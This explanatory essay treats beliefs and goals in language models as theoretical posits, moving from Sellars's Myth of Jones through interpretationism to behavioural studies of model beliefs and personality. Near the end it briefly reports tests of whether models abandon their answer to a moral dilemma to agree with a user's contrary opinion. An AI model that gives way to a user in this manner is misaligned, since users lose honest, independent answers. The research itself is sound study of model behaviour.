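# Beliefs and goals in language models as theoretical posits

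## Sellars's story of Jones and what a theoretical posit is

A theoretical posit is an entity or state that people assume exists because it explains what they observe, although nobody observes it at the time it is introduced. Physicists posited molecules to explain why a gas presses on the walls of its container and why the pressure rises with heat. Beliefs and desires are a less obvious case. Nobody sees a neighbour's belief that it will rain, but it explains why she takes an umbrella and remarks on the clouds. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1950s over how far a belief is a posit in the way that a molecule is one. The argument now bears on language models too, because researchers explain what the models write by attributing beliefs, goals and internal pictures of the world to them.

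Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, states directed at something that can be true or false. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Eric Rubenstein identifies them by a grammatical test, which is whether they can take a that-clause. People believe that two and two make four and hope that it will not rain, but nobody has a headache that it will rain. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting action by such states. For example, someone might say that Anna went to the station because she wanted to meet her brother and thought his train was due. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argued that the expression "folk psychology" is ambiguous. The ambiguity matters to eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist, because that view depends on there being a false theory that posits beliefs, and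 a mere practice cannot be false.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The program writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the computation again, over and over. A neural network does the computation. It is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token and uses simple arithmetic to turn it into a new list. The weights are the fixed numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Developers set them by training, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next in a very large body of writing. Further training then makes the network answer questions and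 follow instructions. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute while the model processes a particular text. They differ from text to text, while the weights change only if somebody trains the model again. Large models have billions of weights or more. Anyone who has a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, and can also alter them and run the model again to see what changes. The numbers are not labelled, though, so finding out what a given activation contributes to an answer takes research.

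### The story of Jones

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to 1956, when the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, attacked a picture of self-knowledge that philosophers had inherited from Descartes. On that picture, people know their own thoughts first and best, and they get the concept of a thought by noticing the thoughts they have. Sellars objected that people must already have the concept of a thought to notice something as a thought, so the concept cannot come from noticing. He offered another account of its origin, in the form of a story he called anthropological science fiction. The story did not have to be true history because, according to *Wilfrid Sellars's “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument*, a coherent alternative was enough to show that nobody is forced to accept the inherited picture.

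The story begins with prehistoric people who have no concept of a thought. They speak a "Rylean" language, named after Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who had analysed talk of the mind as talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Their basic words stand for public properties of public objects. They can say what a man did and, with if-then sentences, what he would do if a stranger came to the door. They can also talk about speech, and remark that an utterance means such and such, is about the moon, or is false. They have rough theories about why two things that look alike behave differently.

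Sellars then introduces a genius called Jones, who has noticed that people often talk aloud about what they are doing, in ways that fit their conduct, but behave just as intelligently when they say nothing. Rubenstein's example is a person changing a kitchen faucet who reads some of the instructions aloud, announces the next step, and then continues in silence just as sensibly. Jones proposes that something like speech goes on inside the person on all these occasions, and that any audible words are only the end of a process that starts with this "inner speech". So when a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones's theory is that the inner utterance, not the sound, is the real cause of the eating, given the hunger. Jones calls these inner utterances thoughts.

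Thoughts are thus inner episodes, events inside a person that are not themselves overt behaviour. They happen, and they cause other things to happen. The inflammability of a piece of wood, by contrast, is only a fact about what the wood would do near a flame, and Sellars agrees with Ryle that it is a mistake to picture this as a hidden burning. A belief in the ordinary sense need not happen at any particular time, since a man can believe for forty years that his father was born in Leeds and hardly ever think of it. Jones's theory therefore covers thoughts directly, and standing attitudes such as belief only by extension, through the thoughts and actions they incline people towards.

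Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as a conditional: if a community with certain conceptual resources learned a certain theory and went through a certain training, its members would acquire the concept of a thought. Critics have mostly attacked the idea of such a community. Ausonio Marras thought it incoherent, and Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it too implausible to take seriously, since it is hard to imagine people who discuss the meaning of one another's remarks but have no idea that anyone thinks. The objection also affects Jones's theory, which takes the notions of meaning and reference from speech. If one cannot grasp what it is for an utterance to mean something without already grasping what it is to think something, then Jones presupposes the concept he is meant to introduce. Sellars replies that people apply words like "means" and "true" first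 to speech and only afterwards to thoughts. Jones explains why people speak by citing thoughts that have meaning, but he does not define the meaning of speech in terms of thoughts.

### Bridges, models and commentaries

Sellars has Jones reason much as a scientist does, and he interrupts the story to describe how scientists construct theories. In the tidiest version, they postulate a domain of entities that behave according to a few basic principles, and then correlate complexes of these entities with things that people can observe. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, a statement about the volume, pressure and temperature of the gas in a vessel is correlated with a statement about the statistics of a population of molecules. Philosophers of science call this link a bridge principle. Sellars speaks of temporary bridges, which hold "until further notice".

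The textbook derivation of Boyle's law shows what the bridges are for. If N molecules of mass m move about in a vessel of volume V and strike its walls with an average force P per unit area, then PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds. This equation is only about molecules. One bridge equates P with the pressure that a gauge registers. Another relates the temperature T to the molecules' average energy of motion by m⟨v²⟩/2 = 3kT/2, where k is a constant. Together they give PV = NkT, so at a fixed temperature pressure is inversely proportional to volume, as Robert Boyle had found by experiment in the seventeenth century. The theory explains Boyle's law in Sellars's sense because a counterpart of the law follows from a small set of postulates about things that nobody has observed.

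Sellars immediately qualified this account, as he put it, almost beyond recognition. Scientists usually start from a model rather than from abstract postulates that they then try to fit to the facts. The model consists of familiar objects that behave in familiar ways, chosen to show how the puzzling facts would arise if the world were made of such things. For gases, the model is a crowd of tiny hard balls in motion. A commentary accompanies the model and limits the analogy between the familiar objects and the new entities. Rubenstein's example is billiard balls, which physicists once used as a model for the parts of an atom. The hardness and roundness carried over, but the stripes did not. Sellars adds that the commentary limits the analogy "not precisely nor in all respects". This looseness is useful because it can leave open for years whether some feature of the model carries over, and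 later experiments may settle the question.

Jones also uses a model, speech out loud, so thoughts, like utterances, mean something and are about something. The commentary removes the physical side of speech, since thinking involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. "Inner speech" does not mean the words that people sometimes seem to hear in their heads. Jones does not yet have the concept of a mental image, and he introduces thoughts without supposing that anybody feels them or is aware of them. He also need not suppose that people could think before they could talk. On his theory, the ability to have thoughts may well come with learning a language, and silent thought may come later still.

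On Sellars's account, a theoretical posit can be as real as anything we observe. Some empiricists of the time treated molecules as devices for calculating one observation from another, and denied that they existed in any further sense. Sellars thought they had mistaken a difference between two ways of talking, theoretical and non-theoretical, for a difference between two ways of existing. For him, the fact that molecules are unobserved is a fact about how the word "molecule" came into use. Jones likewise introduces thoughts as unobserved, but he can still have good reason to think they exist. Sellars says thoughts are "in" people as molecular impacts are "in" a gas, not as a ghost might be in a machine, the image Ryle used to mock Descartes.

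### What a psychological posit leaves open

In the story, Jones is a forerunner of behaviourism, the movement that tried to build psychology on observable behaviour. Sellars distinguishes behaviourism as a doctrine about meaning, which holds that everyday words for the mind are really words for behaviour, from behaviourism as a method, which requires only that psychologists introduce their own concepts to explain observable behaviour. Many behaviourists went further and demanded that every concept in psychology be explicitly defined in terms of behaviour. Sellars thought this needlessly strict, since physics and chemistry have no such rule. A chemist does not define an atom as a pattern of colours and weights in the laboratory. Similarly, a psychologist may posit a state, say what it does, and use behaviour as evidence for it, without identifying the state with any behaviour or disposition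 to behave.

In section 55 of the essay, Sellars also denies that the posit must be something in the nerves. The theoretical terms of such a psychology are not defined by reference to nerves, synapses or neural impulses, and a theory of behaviour is not as such a physiological theory. As a matter of logic, he argues, a framework of concepts can explain behaviour whether or not anybody has identified its concepts with those of neurophysiology. If Jones's theory lets people predict what their neighbours will do, and explains conduct that was baffling before, that success counts in favour of thoughts even if nobody in the society has examined a brain or can say what thoughts are made of.

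The question can still arise, because Sellars says that every science of the human organism works under the ideal of a coherent system in which the results of each have an intelligible place. People use a theoretical term to explain the phenomena for which they introduced it, but the term is also a candidate for integration into the total picture. He counts both roles as part of its meaning, which therefore already includes what people can reasonably expect about the integration. Where they can expect nothing definite, the concept is close to what he calls a pure theoretical concept. He imagines chemists who develop a successful theory of chemical reactions before anyone has noticed electricity or magnetism, and who use its concepts only within chemistry. Later, when physicists have a theory of electromagnetism, it becomes reasonable to identify some of the chemists' concepts with concepts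 of that theory. The chemists did not mean electromagnetism all along, and they were not wrong to go ahead without it. Sellars warns against identifying concepts too early, but he allows that guesses about how two sciences fit together may prompt useful research.

Thoughts are in the same position. Sellars reports in section 58 that many people would say it is already reasonable to identify thoughts with complex events in the cerebral cortex that work along the lines of a calculating machine. Jones has no such idea. Sellars writes that thoughts may "turn out" (the quotation marks are his) to be cortical events, a phrase that fits a discovery better than a definition. Jones's theory leaves other outcomes open, and someone who believed that a separate soul does the thinking could accept everything Jones says about thoughts and behaviour.

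In a language model, activations and weights take the place of the cortex. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the same event in fifty different ways, gets answers that agree, and explains the agreement by saying that the model believes the event took place. She has not said which activations, if any, make up the belief, and her explanation may be good or bad before anyone looks for them. But others can try to identify the belief with particular activations. Much of the disagreement about beliefs in language models is about how much weight to give a belief's role in explaining answers and how much to give its possible identification with activations.

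### From theory to report

In the last part of the story, Jones teaches his fellows to use the theory on one another, so that Tom, watching Dick, can say that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can say the same of himself by observing his own behaviour. Jones then trains him, applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour strongly supports the claim, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can describe his own thoughts fairly reliably without observing his behaviour, so concepts that began as theoretical can now also be used to report thoughts. This training can be compared to that of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, stresses that Dick's new authority is modest. His reports are generally more reliable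 than Tom's guesses, but on any given occasion Dick may be wrong about what he is thinking and Tom right.

For this reason Sellars writes that it would be "most misleading" to say that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts, and in an earlier passage he calls the statement incorrect. The contrast between theory and observation helps explain these concepts, because they work as though somebody had introduced them by postulation. But people now also use them to make reports without inferring anything from evidence. Behaviour is still evidence for thoughts, and this is built into the concept, just as it is built into talk of molecules that the behaviour of gases is evidence for them.

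The caveat is hard to interpret because electrons have also gained a reporting use, at least among physicists. Rubenstein mentions a physicist who looks at a puff of smoke in a cloud chamber and sees, without inference, that an electron has passed. Few people would conclude from this that electrons are no longer theoretical posits. Whether the concept of a thought is theoretical seems to depend on whether "theoretical" describes how a concept was introduced or how people apply it now.

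Interpreters have drawn different conclusions about folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* names the 1956 essay as an important source of the idea that everyday understanding of the mind is a theory. Psychologists who hold that children acquire a theory-like grasp of other minds, a position called "theory theory", trace their programme to the essay. Others take the caveat literally. They hold that Sellars modelled folk-psychological practice on theoretical reasoning but never claimed that its concepts are theoretical, so no scientific theory could replace it. A third reading lies between these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains his later distinction between the "manifest image", the framework in which people ordinarily see themselves and the world, and the "scientific image", which scientists build by postulating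 new kinds of basic object. Jones postulates new states of persons but no new basic objects, so on this reading his theory is at most a forerunner of a scientific one. deVries (2006), in *Folk Psychology, Theories and the Sellarsian Roots*, describes the original proposal as the claim that psychological concepts are *like* theoretical concepts, and asks how far the later research programmes extend or depart from it.

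In the 1980s, Garfield counted four books on the foundations of cognitive science, his own among them, whose authors all claimed Sellars as an ancestor and agreed on almost nothing else. William Lycan and Garfield were realists about belief, Daniel Dennett was an instrumentalist, and Paul Churchland held that there are no beliefs. Garfield accepts much of what Churchland needs. He agrees that Jones's theory is empirical and so may be false, and that thoughts, as theoretical entities, are only as secure as the theory that posits them. But he denies that this puts every statement about belief at risk. Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is mostly just saying that snow is white. But someone applies a theory to himself when he concludes that he must believe, without having realised it, that his father wants to kill him, because nothing else explains his own behaviour. Garfield argues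 that only judgements of this second kind are open to error in the way the theory is.

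## The view that behaviour is enough to justify the posits

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, a researcher who explains a model's consistent answers by a belief does not need to find that belief among the activations. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed interpretationism from the 1970s onwards, mostly with people in mind, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

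The condition mentions rationality because a belief alone is not enough to predict an action. Someone who believes it will rain may take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, or leave the hose in the shed if she wants the garden watered. Predicting what she will do from her belief therefore requires assuming that she has a certain desire and that she will do what would serve it if the belief were true. So interpretationists test attributions of belief and desire together, and a failed prediction does not by itself show which assumption is wrong.

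Sellars took predictive success only as a good reason to think that thoughts exist. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has beliefs just in case we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. On their view, later discoveries about its internal workings can explain how it comes to have beliefs, but cannot show that it has none unless they also undermine the predictions. Many experimenters need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of beliefs.

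Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give two reasons for taking the stronger claim seriously. Ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to one another, although they were badly wrong about what goes on inside the body. And if aliens behaved much as people do but had entirely different insides, it would seem arbitrary to deny that they have beliefs.

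### When an explanation is good enough

"Well enough" needs a definition, because people can explain almost anything by desires if they try. Lederman and Mahowald require an explanation to make accurate predictions that are easy to derive and that hold in a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances. Someone who says that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground cannot say in advance when the apple will want this, so the explanation predicts nothing. But if we say that a customer wants coffee, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would describe the customer more accurately, but nobody could use it to predict whether she will order.

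On this standard an observer can be wrong about whether a system has beliefs. A person might talk for an hour with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answered by simple pattern matching, and become convinced that it had opinions. But anyone who describes ELIZA as a lookup table can predict more of what it does, including its mistakes, so interpretationists deny that it has beliefs. They don't require beliefs and desires to explain everything a system does. Nobody explains shivering, digestion or slips of the tongue that way, but people still count as having beliefs because beliefs and desires explain enough of their other behaviour.

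According to Lederman and Mahowald, the case for attributing beliefs is stronger for language models than for ELIZA, because a language model's behaviour is so hard to explain in terms of how the model works. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would involve the training text, the training objective and the learned weights, and no one could derive the answer from these by hand. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has ordinary beliefs about such professors. Attributing a belief can be useful even when the model has invented a fact. If the model adds, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer who attributes this belief to it can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.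 If its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, the attribution would stop being useful, and if its answers about everything did so, interpretationists would conclude that the model has no beliefs.

### Names that nobody had used before

The main competing account comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. If it is right, a model's words have only derivative meaning, like the words on a photocopy. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because its words trace back causally to an author who was writing about him, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

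Models write sentences that no one has written before, which is an obvious objection to bibliotechnism, but Lederman and Mahowald think the view survives it. They imagine a crude program that takes a sentence from human text and replaces a name in it with another at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words and grammatical form come from humans. They argue that much of what language models write is meaningful in the same derivative way.

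New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state some facts using the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, no human text uses the name for him, so it cannot have inherited its reference as a photocopied name does. On the standard theory of naming, which goes back to Saul Kripke, somebody introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If the model intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, this theory explains the name's reference in the usual way.

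A bibliotechnist has to find the intention in some human being instead. One candidate is the people who rate answers during a model's later training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too. The developers may have had a general intention that the words should mean something, much as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But a different team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if that changed what the text means. The user doesn't seem essential either, since a program that generated random prompts might produce this one by chance. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but they object that readers can find meaning where there is none. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before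 wet days, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, though the frog would not have said anything in English.

The argument is for people who already give interpretationism some credence, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Its weakest point is the judgement that "Marion Starlight" really refers to Robespierre. One can say that the text merely reads as if it did, but this means rejecting a strong intuition. A bibliotechnist might also say that models copy the pattern of renaming from human writers, who often use pseudonyms. That would explain why the sentences have the right form, but not what makes the name refer to Robespierre.

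### From a behavioural test to a trait

Examples such as Marion Starlight show at most that one attribution is convenient on one occasion. Psychologists have more systematic methods, and *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying them to language models. Machine psychology studies AI systems through behavioural experiments of the kind used on people and animals. The experimenters learn about the model without access to its internal representations, which *MacBehaviour* (2024), a paper on software for running such experiments, describes as treating it as a black box. The aim is to find patterns of behaviour and the computations behind them, whereas ordinary benchmarks only score how well a model performs.

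Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use an example to explain why scores are not enough. Two negotiators win the same discount, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats. An observer who records only the discount cannot tell them apart, and would be unprepared for what each does next. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to vary the circumstances systematically until different strategies lead to different actions. They see this as a complement to interpretability, which studies internal representations.

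*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is an example of inferring a trait from performance on a test. The trait is mentalization, the ability to infer what others believe and intend and to choose accordingly. Language models do well on stories that test it in people, but small changes to the stories can make them fail, so a correct answer may come from a shallow shortcut. Sohail and colleagues therefore used games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to what the employee does.

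The researchers wrote down several ways of playing this game as equations. A player who only learns which choice has been rewarded most needs no idea of an opponent. A slightly more sophisticated player keeps track of how often the employer inspects and responds to that. In the most sophisticated strategy, "influence play", the player also anticipates how her own choices will change what the employer expects, and so in effect has beliefs about the employer's beliefs. The researchers fitted each equation to the recorded choices and compared how well the equations predicted them. Influence play best fitted the choices of 67 human players, so the researchers attributed this kind of reasoning to them. Using the same methods, they found signs of mentalizing in language models, though the degree varied widely with the model's developer and size. In a second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors against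 opponents of varying sophistication, OpenAI's GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human players.

In a further condition, the researchers had models first predict the employer's choice and then derived the best reply from the prediction. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than chance. GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 to 27.8 and predicted better than chance. The payoffs alone might have suggested that both models understood the opponent better, which is why the fitting matters. But even the fitted equations justify a posit only by comparison. Influence play fitted better than the other strategies the researchers thought to include, and another researcher may come up with one that fits better still.

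The approach is common in economics. A commenter on a blog post about language models compared it with a well-known 1987 article in which John Rust used Harold Zurcher's recorded decisions to work out how Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. According to the commenter, Rust's method did not require him to talk to Zurcher, or even to know that Zurcher was human.

### One number behind sixteen answers

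Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist condition into a statistical test. If a model has a degree of belief about something, every relevant answer and decision should depend on it, and an observer who infers the belief from some of them should be able to predict the rest.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on three kinds of case. In the first, the model received a patient's profile from an American health survey, including age, weight and medical history, and was asked about whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it received the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out from conversation who among them is secretly a werewolf. The transcript showed the game as one of the innocent players saw it, and the questions were about whether a named player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science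 experiment and judged which of two groups of participants would score higher on average. There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model was asked sixteen questions about each case, in separate runs. Three questions asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

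Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets with three framings. The first gave a threshold, such as screening if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. The second offered a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The third made missing a sick patient r times as bad as screening a healthy one. These are the same problem for somebody who only wants the best average result. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when pr is at least 1 − p, which means p is at least 1/(r + 1), and the third framing leads to the same inequality. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

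The belief enters as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from several observed ones that it is supposed to explain. Smolin and Wilder call it z. It lies between 0 and 1, and each case has its own value. The model's answers to the sixteen questions may vary by chance, but once z is fixed, the statistical model treats them as independent, so z has to account for everything that they have in common. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the answers scatter around z. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes follows

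logit Pr(yes) = a_j + b_j · logit z, with b_j greater than 0,

where the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The numbers a_j and b_j belong to the question and are the same for all cases.

The requirement that b_j be positive keeps the test from being trivial. With no restriction on how answers depend on z, a single number could encode any behaviour, since its decimal digits could list the sixteen answers. If b_j is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely, which is how a belief that the patient is ill should affect a decision to screen. Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers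 to the probability questions.

Smolin and Wilder measure the accuracy of the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models reached 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse, and accuracy broadly followed a general ranking of capability. In a small model, a higher z made a yes only slightly more likely, with a lot of noise, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a program could read all sixteen answers. This excluded almost no cases for most models, but it excluded more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so that model's Werewolf results come from a selected group of cases.

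### New framings and new subjects

So far the observer had seen other examples of each question. In a harder test Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in a framing that they had left out of the fitting. This requires a rule that covers all framings at once, and they used

logit Pr(act) = a + b[logit z − logit t],

where t is the threshold that the instructions imply and a and b no longer depend on the framing. Suppose a = 0, b = 3 and z = 0.6, so that the model gives the disease odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A threshold of one third corresponds to odds of 0.5. With a = 0 the formula says that the odds of acting are the ratio of these two numbers, raised to the power b. That makes 3³ = 27, and the chance of acting is 27/28, about 0.96. If the threshold is three quarters instead, its odds are 3, the ratio is 0.5, and the odds of acting are 0.125, which gives a chance of about 0.11. (This second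 threshold lies well above those that Smolin and Wilder tried.) The value of b determines how sharply the model distinguishes the two situations. With b = 1 the chances would be 0.75 and 0.33, and an observer who knew z exactly would still often be wrong about the decision.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three subjects, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed highly accurate throughout, with concordance close to 1 and roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation accounted for. They were less accurate when Smolin and Wilder inferred z only from the probability questions and Werewolf was the new subject. Accuracy fell much more for the weaker models when the framing or the subject was new.

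Some behaviour that looks incoherent is compatible with a single z. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The formula represents this reluctance as a lower a for bets. If a falls from 0 to −2 in the example, the chance of acting at a threshold of one third drops from 0.96 to about 0.79, and the model behaves as if the threshold were 0.49. That makes it bad at following instructions, or perhaps averse to risk, but its chance of acting still rises and falls with one underlying quantity. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though these need not be probabilities that the models apply correctly.

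Other patterns would count against a single z. If z is 0.6 for one patient and 0.2 for another, the model should be more willing to act on the first under any framing, because every curve rises with z. If, across many such pairs, it gave the first patient the higher probability but preferred to bet on the second, no single number per patient could fit both kinds of answer. Two numbers per patient would also do better than one if the bets agreed with one another from patient to patient, and the probability reports did too, but neither helped to predict the other. Smolin and Wilder tried two numbers for every model and every subject, and the predictions hardly improved, so the weak models' errors look more like noise than like a second, competing belief. Noise can also be a problem, because there is no reason to call z a belief if it predicts nothing.

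For the best models, the answer to a single direct request for a probability improved predictions over guessing by more than 90 per cent as much as all the other answers combined. So asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to find out how likely it thinks something is, at least on these subjects. This is much less reliable for weak models.

### Whose belief it is

z has one value for each case and model, but a model's answers can also depend on the text it has just produced. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took two of the nine models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and thirty cases from each subject. For each case they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the thing in question was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation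 in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The model's later decisions after a piece of reasoning were predicted better, sometimes much better, by probabilities it gave after the same piece than by probabilities it gave after a different one.

A claim such as "the model believes this player is the werewolf" may be about the weights, which all conversations share, or about one conversation with its particular history. The weights explain part of the agreement, since answers from a different line of reasoning still had some predictive value. An interpretationist can use predictive success to decide which of the two has the belief, and these experiments support attributing it partly to each.

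Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that they have found any beliefs. One reason for doubt is that some systems to which nobody would attribute beliefs can easily pass the test. Suppose a hospital calculator uses a formula to compute the risk of kidney disease from a patient's profile and recommends screening above a threshold. A single z would predict its output perfectly. The interpretationist can answer, as in the case of ELIZA, that the formula itself predicts the calculator's output just as easily and that the calculator can do nothing else. The argument therefore depends heavily on the breadth of what language models do, and three subjects provide only initial evidence of that breadth. Smolin and Wilder's questions each concerned a yes-or-no matter and a single decision, and they say that the approach is still unproven on longer tasks.

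Other sceptics object to the word "belief". In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker gives up "beliefs", "subjective distributions", "representations" and several more terms because the audience finds each too human. The speaker points out that people's reported beliefs also vary with how they are asked and often fail to explain what they do. A reader, Dale Lehman, replied that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness that computers lack and invites the public to treat a program as a person. Interpretationists deny that belief requires consciousness, and Lederman and Mahowald, who think the case for beliefs in language models is worth taking seriously, doubt that the models are conscious. Lehman's worry about the public does not depend on whether belief requires consciousness.

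### Traits that did not hold up

The same methods can also provide evidence against a posit, and they have often done so for personality. Psychologists infer a trait such as extraversion from a questionnaire. If people who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends quickly in a new place, and so on for ten items, psychologists suppose that one underlying trait produces the agreement and use the average of the ten answers to measure it. Language models can also answer these questionnaires, and many researchers have reported the averages as the models' personalities.

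Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*) checked whether language models' questionnaire answers have the structure that justifies averaging them. They gave 365 people two questionnaires, one on six general dimensions of personality and one on "dark" traits such as sadism and entitlement, and collected about 400 completed sets each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables that would account for the correlations between items.

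In the human answers, the items grouped roughly as the theory predicts, although with seven factors instead of six and some items out of place. The models' answers did not show this grouping. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same reply to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the other two models' answers had too little in common to suggest any underlying factor. On the general questionnaire, the first factor for both consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whichever trait they measured. That would fit answers that follow the wording more than the content. People who scored high on honesty and humility scored low on the dark traits, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlation was positive, at about 0.4. If the researchers had looked only at averages, they would have reported that this model was more sadistic than people, and might have warned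 that it was unsafe.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that questionnaires made for people do not validly measure the same traits in language models, and that the models may not have those traits. They support the first claim better than the second, and they acknowledge that their kind of analysis cannot prove or disprove that a latent trait exists. They follow an account of validity on which a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and causes the answers. An interpretationist denies that any question of existence remains once everyone agrees on what the attribution predicts. For her, the study shows that attributing these human traits to models from these questionnaires predicts little, which is reason enough to drop the attribution.

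Peereboom and colleagues explicitly assume that each model is a population from which every run draws a new respondent, and a defender of traits can reject this assumption. If a model is more like one individual, then 400 runs are like one person filling in the form 400 times, and the differences between runs are slips and moods. Factor analysis would then fail because it needs differences in the trait itself. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every sadism item in all its runs, which could be a sign of a very stable disposition. Peereboom and colleagues reply that honesty should still correlate negatively with the dark traits, as it does in people. But the human correlation comes from comparing different people, and it need not hold for fluctuations within one person. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem because their data varied across 500 patients or games, about which a model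 could have different beliefs.

The more serious evidence against traits concerns action. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions. After this training, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers were more stable. Models that rated themselves as conscientious also tended to rate themselves as self-controlled, as conscientious people do. On the questionnaires alone, the traits looked better founded than those Peereboom and colleagues had studied, perhaps partly because Han and colleagues pooled several models, whose answers could reflect real differences between them.

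They then gave twelve instruction-trained models tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits. One was a card game that measures risk-taking. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to agree. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, at 82 per cent, was clearly above chance.

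Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits by telling a model to be agreeable or self-controlled. The instruction strongly changed the self-ratings, but it had little effect on how far the model gave in to the user's opinion and no detectable effect on risk-taking. They conclude that training and such instructions shape how models describe themselves without giving them the corresponding dispositions, and that the coherence of the descriptions is an illusion.

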